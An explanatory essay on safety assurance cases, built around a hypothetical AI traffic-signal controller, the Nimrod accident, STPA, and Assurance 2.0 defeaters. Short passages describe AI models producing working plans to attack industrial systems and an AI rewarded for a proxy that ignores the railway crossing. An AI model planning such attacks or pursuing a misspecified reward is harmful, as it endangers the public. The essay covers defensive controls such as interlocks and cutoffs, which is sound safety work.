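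AMLAS is mainly for AI that learns from labelled examples, such as pictures of road signs. Many signal controllers use reinforcement learning instead, so they have no fixed set of examples to inspect. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted the stages for this kind of learning. For the signal AI they would look roughly like this:

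| Stage | Work on the signal AI |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | State what the AI does, where, and which hazards it can contribute to |
| 2. Requirements | Turn "no conflicting greens" into "at most 0.01 unsafe requests an hour" |
| 3. Data | Check the simulator, and write separate plans for training, internal tests and independent tests |
| 4. Learning | Train the model, and record how its score rewards and penalises it |
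| 5. Verification | A separate team runs tests that the developers have not seen |
| 6. Deployment | Try the AI with real controllers, and log the events that lead up to each error |

Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle. It had to reach its goal in at least 60 per cent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in no more than 10 per cent of missions. It appeared to meet all three requirements in the developers' 1,000 random trials and again in 500 random trials by a separate team. That team also ran 250 trials in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle. In these, the vehicle reached its goal only 57.6 per cent of the time and spent an average of 23.48 steps in unsafe zones, so it failed two requirements.

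This is a good argument for tests that begin near danger, although the figures are less clear than they look. A result of 57.6 per cent is 144 successes, only six short of the target, and chance could easily account for the shortfall. The developers' pass is equally uncertain, because a vehicle with a true success rate of 58 per cent could have scored their 60.2 per cent. The 20-step limit applied to each mission, but Imrie and colleagues compared it with the average, which was about 16, so many missions could have exceeded the limit.

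The city's engineers should take the same care with formal checks and have someone else read every formula before trusting its result. Imrie and colleagues' printed formula for reaching the goal contains the code number they had given to a collision, though their results suggest that the software checked the right event.

For the signal AI, similar tests could start with a queue near the tracks, a failed detector or a crowd leaving a football match. If the AI does badly, the developers can penalise the behaviour during training, but that may not remove it. Habli and colleagues describe an AI for treating sepsis that recommended sudden large changes in drug dose in 35 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for doctors. Retraining with a penalty and different inputs reduced this to 8 per cent, still more than double the doctors' rate. The city is therefore right to keep its limits in the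 roadside controllers, where training can't affect them.

### Fallback, officers and attackers

Under C3.1, the controller switches to its fixed plan if the AI's messages stop for five seconds, if too few detectors work, or if the controller rejects three unsafe requests within an hour. It finishes the current stage with the usual yellow and clearance times before switching. The plan is stored in the cabinet, so it remains available if the network fails. Years of operation are reasonable evidence for C3.2, but only if the plan still suits the traffic. The queue detector at junction 41 also has to work under the fixed plan, because that plan is as likely as the AI to back traffic up over the railway.

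C4 should be very limited. Two officers can't check the timings at 62 junctions, so the engineers don't count on them to notice a bad one. The officers declare events such as a marathon, which end the operating conditions, and send patrols to junctions that are flashing. If the city has six patrols, they can direct traffic at six junctions. A faulty software update that set all 62 flashing would overwhelm them, so the city updates no more than five controllers at a time.

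For C5, the engineers assume that an attacker already controls the AI, because they shouldn't count on attackers lacking skill. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos tested ten unnamed AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, and three of them produced working plans in roughly 90 per cent of attempts.

The earlier rate of 0.01 unsafe requests an hour covers only accidents. An attacker could send each junction one every second, or 3,600 an hour. Even if the interlock missed only 1 in 100,000, a conflict would get through somewhere in the city about every 27 minutes. Cutting the AI off after three refusals limits the attacker to three attempts at each junction, or 186 in all, and the chance that any succeeds is about 0.2 per cent. In ordinary operation, three refusals in an hour would hardly ever happen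 by chance, so the rule would rarely cut the AI off unnecessarily.

C5 still fails if the attacker can restore the AI's access, or can reach the controllers and monitors through a maintenance connection. Changing the monitor's table should therefore require opening the cabinet. C5 also covers only conflicting greens and clearance times, so an attacker could still jam traffic across the city by choosing the worst permitted green at every junction until an officer disconnected the AI.

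### Assumptions and remaining doubts

Lee and colleagues point out that statistical arguments are sensitive to assumptions about independence and about rates staying constant. The city's case depends on several assumptions of this kind:

| Assumption | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|
| The AI and the interlock fail independently | One engineer supplied the tables for both |
| The 20 trial days resemble the rest of the year | The trial took place in June, with no ice and no dark rush hours |
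| The junctions are alike enough to add their hours together | An unusual layout causes all the trouble at one junction |
| The trial recorded every conflict | The records come from the controllers, which may report normal operation while they are faulty |
| The AI keeps making 0.01 unsafe requests an hour | The supplier retrains it, or the traffic changes |

The weakest safety claim is probably C2.3. The engineers allowed 6 metres for each vehicle, but two 18-metre lorries among the seven vehicles would need another 24 metres, and the last car would stop on the tracks. Tests with parked cars wouldn't reveal this. The city could leave junction 41 on its fixed plan, with a person watching the crossing, until it has moved the detector. C1 will always remain partly open, because no test can show that a list of hazards is complete.

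These doubts are typical of AI in physical systems. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) argue that assurance for such systems still falls short of what engineers achieve for conventional safety-critical equipment. They propose additions to current methods that "may go some way" to reducing the gaps, a modest claim that is probably fair.

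### A real case: a digital twin of UK airspace

An assurance case for a real AI system looks less finished. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a digital twin, a computer model of the airspace over England that draws on real flight data. The Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company, built the twin to train and test AI air traffic controllers. The twin covers flights above 19,500 feet in the area that the London control centre manages.

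The top claim is that the twin "has sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". It doesn't mention safety, because the twin doesn't control real aircraft. Keane and colleagues support the claim with four arguments, each of which depends on the one before:

1. The stored data match the real world.
2. The twin reproduces past flights as the data recorded them.
3. Its predictions match those past flights.
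4. AI controllers can use the twin properly, and people can assess them in it.

This order helps locate errors. If a predicted aircraft is in the wrong place, the team can replay the recorded flight to see whether the error came from the data or the prediction. The signal engineers could do the same by replaying a recorded rush hour in their simulator before using it to predict traffic. Their case needs this evidence because an AI trained in an inaccurate simulator may have learned behavior that doesn't suit real traffic.

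Some of the evidence is about GPT-5, which writes practice scenarios for the twin. For scenarios without conflicts between aircraft, the benchmarks varied the number of aircraft from 2 to 30, among other things, and averaged the results over ten invented sectors. Keane and colleagues required a perfect score. GPT-5 reached it when software pointed out its mistakes and let it try again, and came close without that help. For more complicated requests, such as two aircraft in line and a third crossing their path, no automatic check was practical, and Keane and colleagues plan to have human controllers score the results.

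Keane and colleagues compared how long simulated and real Boeing 737-800s took to descend. The share of aircraft that had finished descending by a given time differed by at most about 16 percentage points. They set no pass mark, and used visual similarity and improvement on their own earlier results as a starting point. That is reasonable in research, but without a set limit, a reviewer has no basis for rejecting a result. The signal engineers chose their limits before the trial, which makes their case easier to fail and therefore more informative.

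Keane and colleagues acknowledge that their twin can't yet represent holding patterns, and that it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. They also acknowledge assuming that they can assure the twin separately from each AI controller, though the two together might behave in ways that neither does alone. They do not yet claim to have assured the twin, and describe the case as a map of the evidence they still need. A city could also use a draft case to identify missing evidence, as long as nobody treats the draft as permission to switch the AI on.

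### Keeping the case current after retraining

If the supplier retrains the signal AI every month, the city needs to know which parts of its assurance case to check again. Lee and colleagues found that no more than about 10 per cent of the studies they reviewed linked safety claims to monitoring during operation. For updates, they suggest a claim that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular change, supported by evidence that it does no worse than the previous version. But small losses can add up over many updates, as with the small increases in the chlorine dose, so the city should also compare each version with the first one it approved.

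Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes automating much of this work. Each claim becomes a machine-readable record that lists the property, how it was measured, the result, the conditions and a link to the evidence. The record also contains a digital fingerprint of the file that engineers tested. If anyone changes the model, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the old result doesn't count for the new version. Links between records show which claims depend on which components, so software can recheck only the affected part of the case and block an update that fails.

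For the 62 junctions, the links might produce this list:

| Change | Claims to check again |
|---|---|
| Retrained AI | C2.1.1, and how often the AI runs into the limits behind C2.3 to C2.5 |
| Crossing widened from 12 to 15 metres | C2.2 at that junction, which now needs 12.5 seconds instead of 10, and the fixed plan in C3.2 |
| New conflict monitors | C2.1.2, C2.1.3 and C5 |
| Fewer patrols at night | C4, and the limit of five controllers per update |
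| New tram line | C1, and then every claim for the junctions on its route |

Retraining affects few claims because the controllers enforce the limits. The city can check C2.1.1 by running the new model alongside the old one for a week without sending its requests to the street. Across all 62 junctions, that gives 10,416 junction-hours, in which a model at the permitted rate would make about 104 unsafe requests. The city accepts the new model if it makes no more than 87, which gives 95 per cent confidence that its true rate is within the limit. This test can't show the traffic that the new model's own decisions would create, so the city should then try it at a few junctions before using it at all 62.

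Zhao demonstrated the idea only on a chatbot that answers questions from a collection of documents. The example added 2,000 documents rated 80 per cent accurate to 8,000 rated 95 per cent, and the software computed a new accuracy of 92 per cent as a weighted average. Such an average would be dangerous for traffic signals. If the new model made no unsafe requests at 61 junctions and one every two hours at the last, the average would be 0.008 an hour per junction, which is within the limit. So the city has to apply the limit to each junction separately.

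The links can also be incomplete. Suppose nobody recorded that C2.1.3 depends on two engineers drawing up the conflict tables separately. If a new contractor then uses one file for both, the software won't flag C2.1.3 for rechecking. Some claims, most obviously C1, can't be reduced to a measurement. For those, Zhao suggests that an expert sign a review before the update can proceed.

In Zhao's example, monitoring continues after release. The chatbot's error rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent, probably because users have started asking about subjects that its documents don't cover well. The software alerts the engineers at 3 per cent and restores the previous version above 4 per cent. But the previous version has no better documents on those subjects, so it may make just as many errors. The signal AI would have the same problem if a new shopping centre changed the traffic, because the older model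 would be even less suited to the new conditions. The city should restore an older model only when the update itself caused the problem, and otherwise switch the affected junctions to a fixed plan based on new traffic counts.

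## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the fault

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. About eighteen months earlier, the manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet, but it missed the danger. An official inquiry later reconstructed in unusual detail how people wrote and reviewed the safety case. AI played no part in the accident, but a city or utility could make the same mistakes with an AI controller.

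Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and wrote its report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded in the executive summary that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have prevented the loss (reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*).

### How the fire started

The fuel most likely came from a tank that overflowed during air-to-air refuelling. It left through a valve, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a compartment next to another tank. There it ignited on a duct carrying hot air from the engines. The crew could not reach the fire, and the compartment had no automatic extinguisher.

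The danger had built up over twenty years. The original manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969. Its successor, British Aerospace, added an air-conditioning unit in about 1979, which kept the duct in use during flight. British Aerospace then added a permanent refuelling system in about 1989.

If the overflow explanation is right, no part of the aircraft failed. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and the crew and maintainers made no mistakes. A search for parts that might break would therefore have missed this hazard. It would have been more likely to find a leak from a pipe coupling, which is the second most likely explanation.

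### How the safety case went wrong

BAE Systems, formerly British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The customer, the ministry's Nimrod project team, carried out the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the report as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

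BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire from the hot duct, was in both groups. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.

The project team then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". This was worse than leaving it open, because an open entry would at least have shown later readers that the work was unfinished. In November 2004, a duct of the same kind burst on another Nimrod. Work on the safety case had four months left, so the team had time to look at H73 again.

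Many of the safety case's claims about the fire were simply wrong. The Military Aviation Authority lists these errors, and the last column suggests who could have corrected them:

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft | Who could have known |
|---|---|---|
| A system detects and puts out fires in the compartment | The compartment had no such system | Anyone who inspected it |
| The duct is in use only while the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout the flight | Aircrew |
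| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none | Maintainers |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988 and once a fortnight by 2006 | Maintainers |

A simple calculation would have raised doubts about the last claim. At one leak per million flying hours, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,400 aircraft flying nonstop. The mismatch would be smaller if the figure applied to each coupling separately, but maintainers' records would still have been a better source than an estimate.

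The project team put a relatively junior person in charge without enough supervision. It signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports carefully or making sure that operators took part. QinetiQ never clarified its role and sent a poorly briefed person to the main handover meeting. It then signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* gives the companies' first responses. BAE Systems said the cause would never finally be determined, while QinetiQ promised to learn from the report. Most of the wreckage had disappeared, so some doubt about the source of the fuel is fair, but the table contains errors regardless of where the fuel came from.

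### Why nobody caught the errors

The Nimrod's 30 years of flying were weaker evidence of safety than many of the people involved thought. They assumed it was "safe anyway", but the permanent refuelling system dated from about 1989, so in 2001 the fleet had only about 12 years' experience of the combination that caused the fire. The RAF also began flying these ageing aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. Each time a supplier retrains an AI signal controller, the controller's earlier record similarly becomes weaker evidence of its safety.

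The assumption that the aircraft was already safe also reduced the safety case to producing a document that somebody could sign. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The ministry's logistics organisation was also under pressure to cut its costs by 20 per cent in five years, so it had little reason to reopen the safety case once it was finished.

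Each of the three organisations could leave the difficult questions to another. Suppose each would miss a given hazard one time in ten. If all three examine the aircraft independently, together they miss one hazard in a thousand. If the second and third look only at the first one's slides, together they still miss one in ten. This is a common-cause failure, like the shared sensor at the water works.

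Length made the gaps harder to see. Haddon-Cave said that consultants often padded military safety cases to justify their invoices, and that the documents gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. The Nimrod's operators did not know that its safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to it. Even a reviewer who knew nothing about aircraft could have asked how many hazards were still open.

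Gaps can be hard to see in diagrams too. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, warned about claims such as "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" whose only support is a reference to the hazard log. In the signal controller's case, claim C2, that each hazard is under control, would look complete in the diagram even if 40 per cent of the log entries were unfinished.

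### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is more fundamental than poor workmanship. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she explained that people who set out to show that something is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She has also suggested that regulators who read such an argument may do the same.

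Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, identifies two more of Leveson's criticisms: engineers often write the safety case after they have finished the design, and they treat it as a document to deliver. Writing the case late makes the bias worse, because concluding that the system is unsafe would then mean an expensive redesign. Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, adds that safety work often covers only the technical parts of a system and assumes that the system will never change.

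Her concern about bias has some support. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult or even impossible to write a safety case free of bias. That doesn't show that safety cases are more prone to bias than other methods, though.

Leveson also argued that there was little rigorous evidence that safety cases work, and that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Critics of safety cases often cite the Nimrod. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses it to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

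### Analysing one AI command

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts look for commands that could lead to harm, whether they come from software, an operator or a manager, and even if nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain how to use it on real projects. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four steps:

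1. Define the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify the commands that could be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

Junction 41 in the imaginary city sends cars along a short road over a railway. The loss is a train hitting a car, and the hazard is a queue of cars standing on the tracks. In the control structure, the supplier trains the AI, two officers watch it, and the AI sends requests to the roadside controller, which runs the lights. A railway signaller controls the trains. The command to analyse is the AI's request to hold cars heading for the railway at a red light.

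Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, lists four ways in which a command can be hazardous:

| Type | The "hold at red" command at junction 41 |
|---|---|
| Needed but not given | The queue approaches the tracks and the light stays green |
| Given when it is unsafe | The red light traps an ambulance |
| Given too early or too late | The light turns red when too many cars are already on their way |
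| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The light turns green again while the road beyond the tracks is still full |

The last row shows a gap in the city's safety case, which specified when junction 41 must stop sending cars but not when it may start again. The queue detector is 42 metres beyond the tracks to leave room for the seven cars that can still arrive after it reports a queue, and those cars fill the space. When the queue starts to move, the detector no longer registers a standing car. If the light turns green at once and the queue stops again, the next cars may have to wait on the tracks. The light should therefore stay red until all seven cars have passed the detector, which takes about 14 seconds if one passes every 2 seconds.

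The fourth step is to work out why the AI might fail to give the command at all. Thomas notes that accidents often occur when a controller's model of the process is wrong. Suppose the AI relies on sensors that count passing cars. The count is zero when the road is empty, but also when it is full of stationary cars. If the AI interpreted zero as empty, it would keep the light green and send more cars. The sensor, the AI and the roadside controller would all be working as designed, as the valve and the duct on the Nimrod were.

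The next step is to examine the higher levels of the control structure. The officers' screens also show zero. The supplier may have rewarded the AI for every car that leaves junction 41, whether or not it gets across the railway. The signaller, who could stop a train, receives no warning of the queue. The city could add a sensor that measures how long a car stays above it, ask the supplier to reward the AI only for cars that have cleared the crossing, and send an alarm to the signaller.

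The signal team's hazard search had covered commands that come too early, too late or not at all. STPA also covers how long a command lasts, and the people and organisations that operate and oversee the equipment. It doesn't estimate how often a hazard will occur or decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It also depends on correct facts. An analyst who believed that the Nimrod's duct was hot only while the engines started would have had little reason to ask what happened during refuelling.

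Engineers can use both methods together, as Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani do with STPA and Goal Structuring Notation in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*. STPA can identify the unsafe commands and their causes, and engineers can then argue in the safety case that the design deals with each one.

### The defenders' replies

In *Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson disputes the claim about accident rates. He regulated offshore oil in Britain after the Piper Alpha disaster and later helped set up Australia's offshore regulator, so he was defending a system he had helped to build. He points out that Leveson gave no source, and argues that published North Sea figures don't support her. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory, so they can't show whether the rules raised or lowered accident rates.

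Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a danger, and says this is why the British and Australian systems depend on a regulator who challenges each case. He also argues that detailed rules don't remove the difficulty of proving safety, because issuing them amounts to promising that anyone who follows them will be safe. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* similarly argues that the committee that writes a standard presumably has a safety argument in mind but generally doesn't record it, so nobody outside the committee can check it.

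Another defence is that the bias isn't specific to safety cases. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer from it too. In a related post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer reports seeing no systematic bias and says some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. These are experienced people's impressions, though, and people find it hard to notice their own bias.

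Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them but write them in-house, make them much shorter and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would look for risks instead of assuming safety. In December 2009 the government announced a new military aviation authority, according to UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009). The authority's manual still calls them safety cases.

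In the most recent reply, from York, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) sets out what a sound case requires, mainly for developers of the most capable AI models. Work on the case should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. Developers should identify hazards, eliminate those they can and reduce the rest. They should record the remaining risk, and a named person should decide whether to accept it. Test results alone are not enough, so the case also has to explain why the evidence supports the claims.

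Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for testing a finished model and calling it safe because the tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aviation, where safety comes from engineering decisions made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Their advice would suit the imaginary city, where moving a queue detector costs much less at the drawing stage than after workers have dug up the road.

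This account describes good practice, but it doesn't fully answer Leveson's criticism. The rules behind the Nimrod safety case already required people to identify, assess and reduce hazards. If defenders dismiss every failure as a badly written safety case, no accident could count against the method. A more useful test is how often organisations with tight budgets and deadlines write good safety cases, and whether another method would do better under the same pressure.

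### Evidence on whether safety cases work

Very little research has tested this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) reviewed the literature in *Safety Cases* and called the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. Their judgment carries some weight because all three work at the University of York, where researchers developed much of the method.

| Evidence | Method | What it found | Main limit |
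|---|---|---|---|
| Vectra, 2003 | Literature review on Britain's safety case rules | Better identification and control of hazards; mixed views on safety culture and cost | Mostly perceptions, not accident rates |
| Rinehart and colleagues, 2017 | Literature review and interviews | Seven claimed benefits, such as better-organised information and clearer responsibility | Interviewees reported on their own work |
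| Accounts of large projects | Descriptions by people involved | Success with safety cases | No comparison with projects that did without |

Vectra's review, quoted by Wilkinson, found that some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before preparing a safety case. This benefit is plausible, but a different exercise might have produced it too. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) asked practitioners directly. Their answers can reveal where they struggle, but not whether their systems are safer, since the Nimrod's project team would probably have spoken well of its safety case in 2005.

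Major accidents are too rare to show quickly whether safety cases reduce them. Suppose 100 oil platforms without safety cases each average one major accident every 1,000 years, and safety cases halve this rate on another 100. The first group would average one accident every 10 years, and the second group one every 20 years. Researchers would need about 68 accidents in total, or around 450 years of data, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Even then, differences in the platforms' age, weather or management might explain the result.

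There is also little evidence for the alternatives to safety cases. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* reports that little is known about whether standards for safety-critical software work. The lack of evidence is a reason to doubt confident claims on either side, but not a reason to prefer fixed rules. Safety cases also cost money that an organisation could spend on other safety work, so showing that they do some good isn't enough to justify them.

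Habli and colleagues suggest studying how safety cases might work and comparing rival explanations. One is that writing the argument helps engineers understand their system better. If so, software that assembles the case automatically could remove much of the benefit, even if it produced a neater document. Another is that the benefit comes from outside review, in which case it matters less who or what writes the first draft.

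A city or utility could collect some of this evidence itself by recording every change the safety case leads to. At junction 41, for example, it might record a longer red light, a new sensor and an alarm to the railway. If a year's work on the case changed nothing about the equipment or how people run it, the money might be better spent elsewhere.

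## Methods for challenging an assurance case, and tests of the reviewers

An independent adviser approved the Nimrod safety case without reading the reports behind it, so an outside signature is by itself weak evidence that a case is sound. Reviewers also need a way to challenge each part of the argument, and a record that keeps each doubt open until someone answers it.

### Three places to attack an argument

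*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) sorts defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt an assurance case, by what they attack. Its example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The last column of the table applies the same sorting to junction 41 in the imaginary city. The engineers there claim that no queue reaches the railway, and their evidence is that a detector held back the traffic in tests with parked cars.

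| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Tweety | Junction 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Tweety is a penguin | Two long lorries in the queue leave the last car on the tracks |
| Undermining | The evidence | Tweety is really a bat | Technicians have replaced the detector since the test |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Tweety is too young to fly | A real queue creeps forward, and the detector may only register cars that stand still |

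Undercutting defeaters are easy to miss because every statement in the diagram can be true. The detector did register the parked cars, but the weak point is the unstated inference that a detector that registers parked cars will also register a queue.

### Counting the doubts

Eliminative argumentation builds confidence by removing reasons for doubt, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620. Goodenough and colleagues apply it to the claim that the keys on a medical device are clearly marked. The evidence is a design review that found nothing ambiguous and logs that show no user errors. They list six doubts about this evidence. The reviewers may have seen an old design or done a poor review. The logs may be inaccurate or cover too few trials. The test users or their working conditions may have been unusual.

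In the example, the developers have answered the first four of six doubts, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. This is read "four out of six", but it isn't a fraction or a probability. Goodenough and colleagues care mainly about the two remaining doubts, because someone can investigate them.

Using the count as a score would encourage cheating. A developer could add 14 trivial doubts, answer them all and raise the count from 4|6 to 18|20 without learning anything about the users or the conditions. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, call this kind of selection "defeater hacking".

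The method also measures a passed test by the doubts it removes. Twenty days without conflicting greens removes the doubt that the AI causes one every week, but does not affect the doubt about icy roads.

### What Assurance 2.0 adds

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International turned these habits into stricter rules. Their method is named after a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Their later paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), sets the standard for acceptance. Developers must examine the doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision.

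Each step of the argument needs a written explanation of why the lower claims prove the higher one. Whatever else the step depends on becomes a side-claim, which a reviewer can attack directly. In the signal case, the engineers divided C2 into one claim per hazard. This proves C2 only if they have found all the hazards that matter, so C1 is the side-claim for that step. C2.1.3, the claim that the AI and the interlock fail independently, is the side-claim for the multiplication that gives 10⁻⁷ conflicting greens an hour. If the engineers had left it out, a reviewer would have had to notice that the multiplication depends on it.

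Evidence enters the argument in two steps. The first is a claim about what someone measured, such as "the logs show no conflicting greens". The second is a claim about what the measurement means, in this case that no conflicting greens occurred. Bloomfield and Rushby use American bombers in the Second World War to show how the second claim may not follow from the first. The aircraft that returned had more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11). The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour on the engines, because aircraft hit there were less likely to return and be counted. Signal logs could similarly miss conflicting greens if a controller stops recording when it fails.

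The rules for handling doubts are in a companion report by Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. An open defeater makes the claim it attacks "unsupported", along with every claim above it. Developers can close it in one of three ways:

- They refute it with evidence, and the original argument stands.
- They confirm it and change the system or the argument.
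- They accept it as a remaining risk, with a written judgement of how likely and how harmful it is.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule and adds that teams need an order of priority because new doubts can appear after the system goes into use.

The rule is strict enough to tempt people to take the third option. A team with a deadline and one open defeater can mark it "acceptable", much as the Nimrod's project team rated the hot duct "Tolerable". Assurance 2.0 makes that decision and the reason for it visible, but this helps only if someone reads the reason.

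The method can also expose a missing case. Suppose a system has two redundant parts, either of which is enough for safety. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that engineers have to show that the system is safe with only the first part working, with only the second, and with both, because two working parts can interfere with each other. At a road junction, for example, the conflict monitor might set the lights flashing while a working controller tries to restart the normal sequence.

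Reviewers rarely have time to challenge every part of an assurance case equally. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps, from describing the system's surroundings to writing the assurance case. They say that the failures behind modern aircraft accidents all began before verification, when engineers had to make sure that the safety requirements covered the hazards. Verification is the step that checks whether the finished system meets those requirements.

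The claim is sweeping, but their main example fits it. MCAS, the software behind two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and dangers of such a fault. For the signal case, this suggests that reviewers should spend more of their time on the list of hazards and less on rechecking that the controller follows its table.

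### One fault behind two failures

A single sensor fault can also defeat the city's claim about conflicting greens. Suppose water gets into a detector under the road and short-circuits it. The detector reports that the main road is empty, so the AI immediately requests a green for the side street. The short also pulls down the cabinet's low-voltage supply, which powers both the controller's conflict check and the conflict monitor. The lamps stay lit because they run on mains power.

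If this happens in 1 of every 1,000 unsafe requests, the effect is the same as when an engineer copied one faulty conflict table into the AI and both safeguards: conflicting greens rise from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁵ an hour. The obvious improvements hardly help:

| Situation | Conflicting greens per hour |
|---|---|
| No common fault, as the engineers assumed | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Common fault in 1 of 1,000 unsafe requests | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
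| The same, with an interlock that otherwise misses a tenth as many | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The same, with an AI that makes half as many unsafe requests | 5.05 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Common fault removed | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

The 20-day trial probably wouldn't reveal the problem, because there is a 74 per cent chance (0.999²⁹⁸) that none of its roughly 298 unsafe requests would involve the common fault.

Suppose a technician notices the shared supply while tracing the wiring. Gohar and colleagues propose recording each defeater on a card that covers what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team will deal with it. A shortened version for this fault might look like this:

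| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim attacked | C2.1.3, the AI and the interlock fail independently |
| Kind | Rebutting |
| Doubt | A short-circuited detector can prompt an unsafe request and cut the interlock's power |
| Raised by | Signal technician, from the wiring diagram |
| When and where | After heavy rain, in any cabinet with the shared supply |
| Effect | Conflicting greens rise from 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻⁵ an hour |
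| Evidence that would answer it | The interlock still works, or the lights flash, at every supply voltage |
| Design change | Separate supply, and a relay that sets the lights flashing when the monitor loses power |
| Status | Open |

While the card is open, the argument above it has no support, even though the other two parts of C2.1 are sound:

```
C0  unsupported
+-- C2  unsupported
    +-- C2.1  unsupported
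        +-- C2.1.1  true
        +-- C2.1.2  true
        +-- C2.1.3  unsupported  <--  open defeater: shared power supply
```

The engineers already have 3,000 bench tests in which the interlock blocked every unsafe request. To judge whether these tests help, they can use a measure that the mathematician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking, and that Assurance 2.0 recommends:

**weight of evidence = log (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if it is false)**

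The bench had a healthy power supply, so the interlock would have passed whether or not a short circuit could disable it. A pass was equally likely in either case, which makes the likelihood ratio 1 and its logarithm 0. The result therefore has no weight as evidence for C2.1.3, although it strongly supports C2.1.2.

Fault injection gives better evidence. Technicians take a cabinet off the street, short each detector in turn and watch how the interlock responds. They also lower the supply from 24 volts to zero in one-volt steps, requesting all 28 pairs of traffic movements at each step. That makes 700 tests, which take about an hour at one every 5 seconds. If a cabinet with the fault had only a 5 per cent chance of passing and a sound one had a 95 per cent chance, the sound cabinet would be 19 times as likely to pass.

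A pass covers only the faults that the technicians thought to inject. Lightning, for example, could damage several parts at once, which a slow drop in voltage doesn't imitate.

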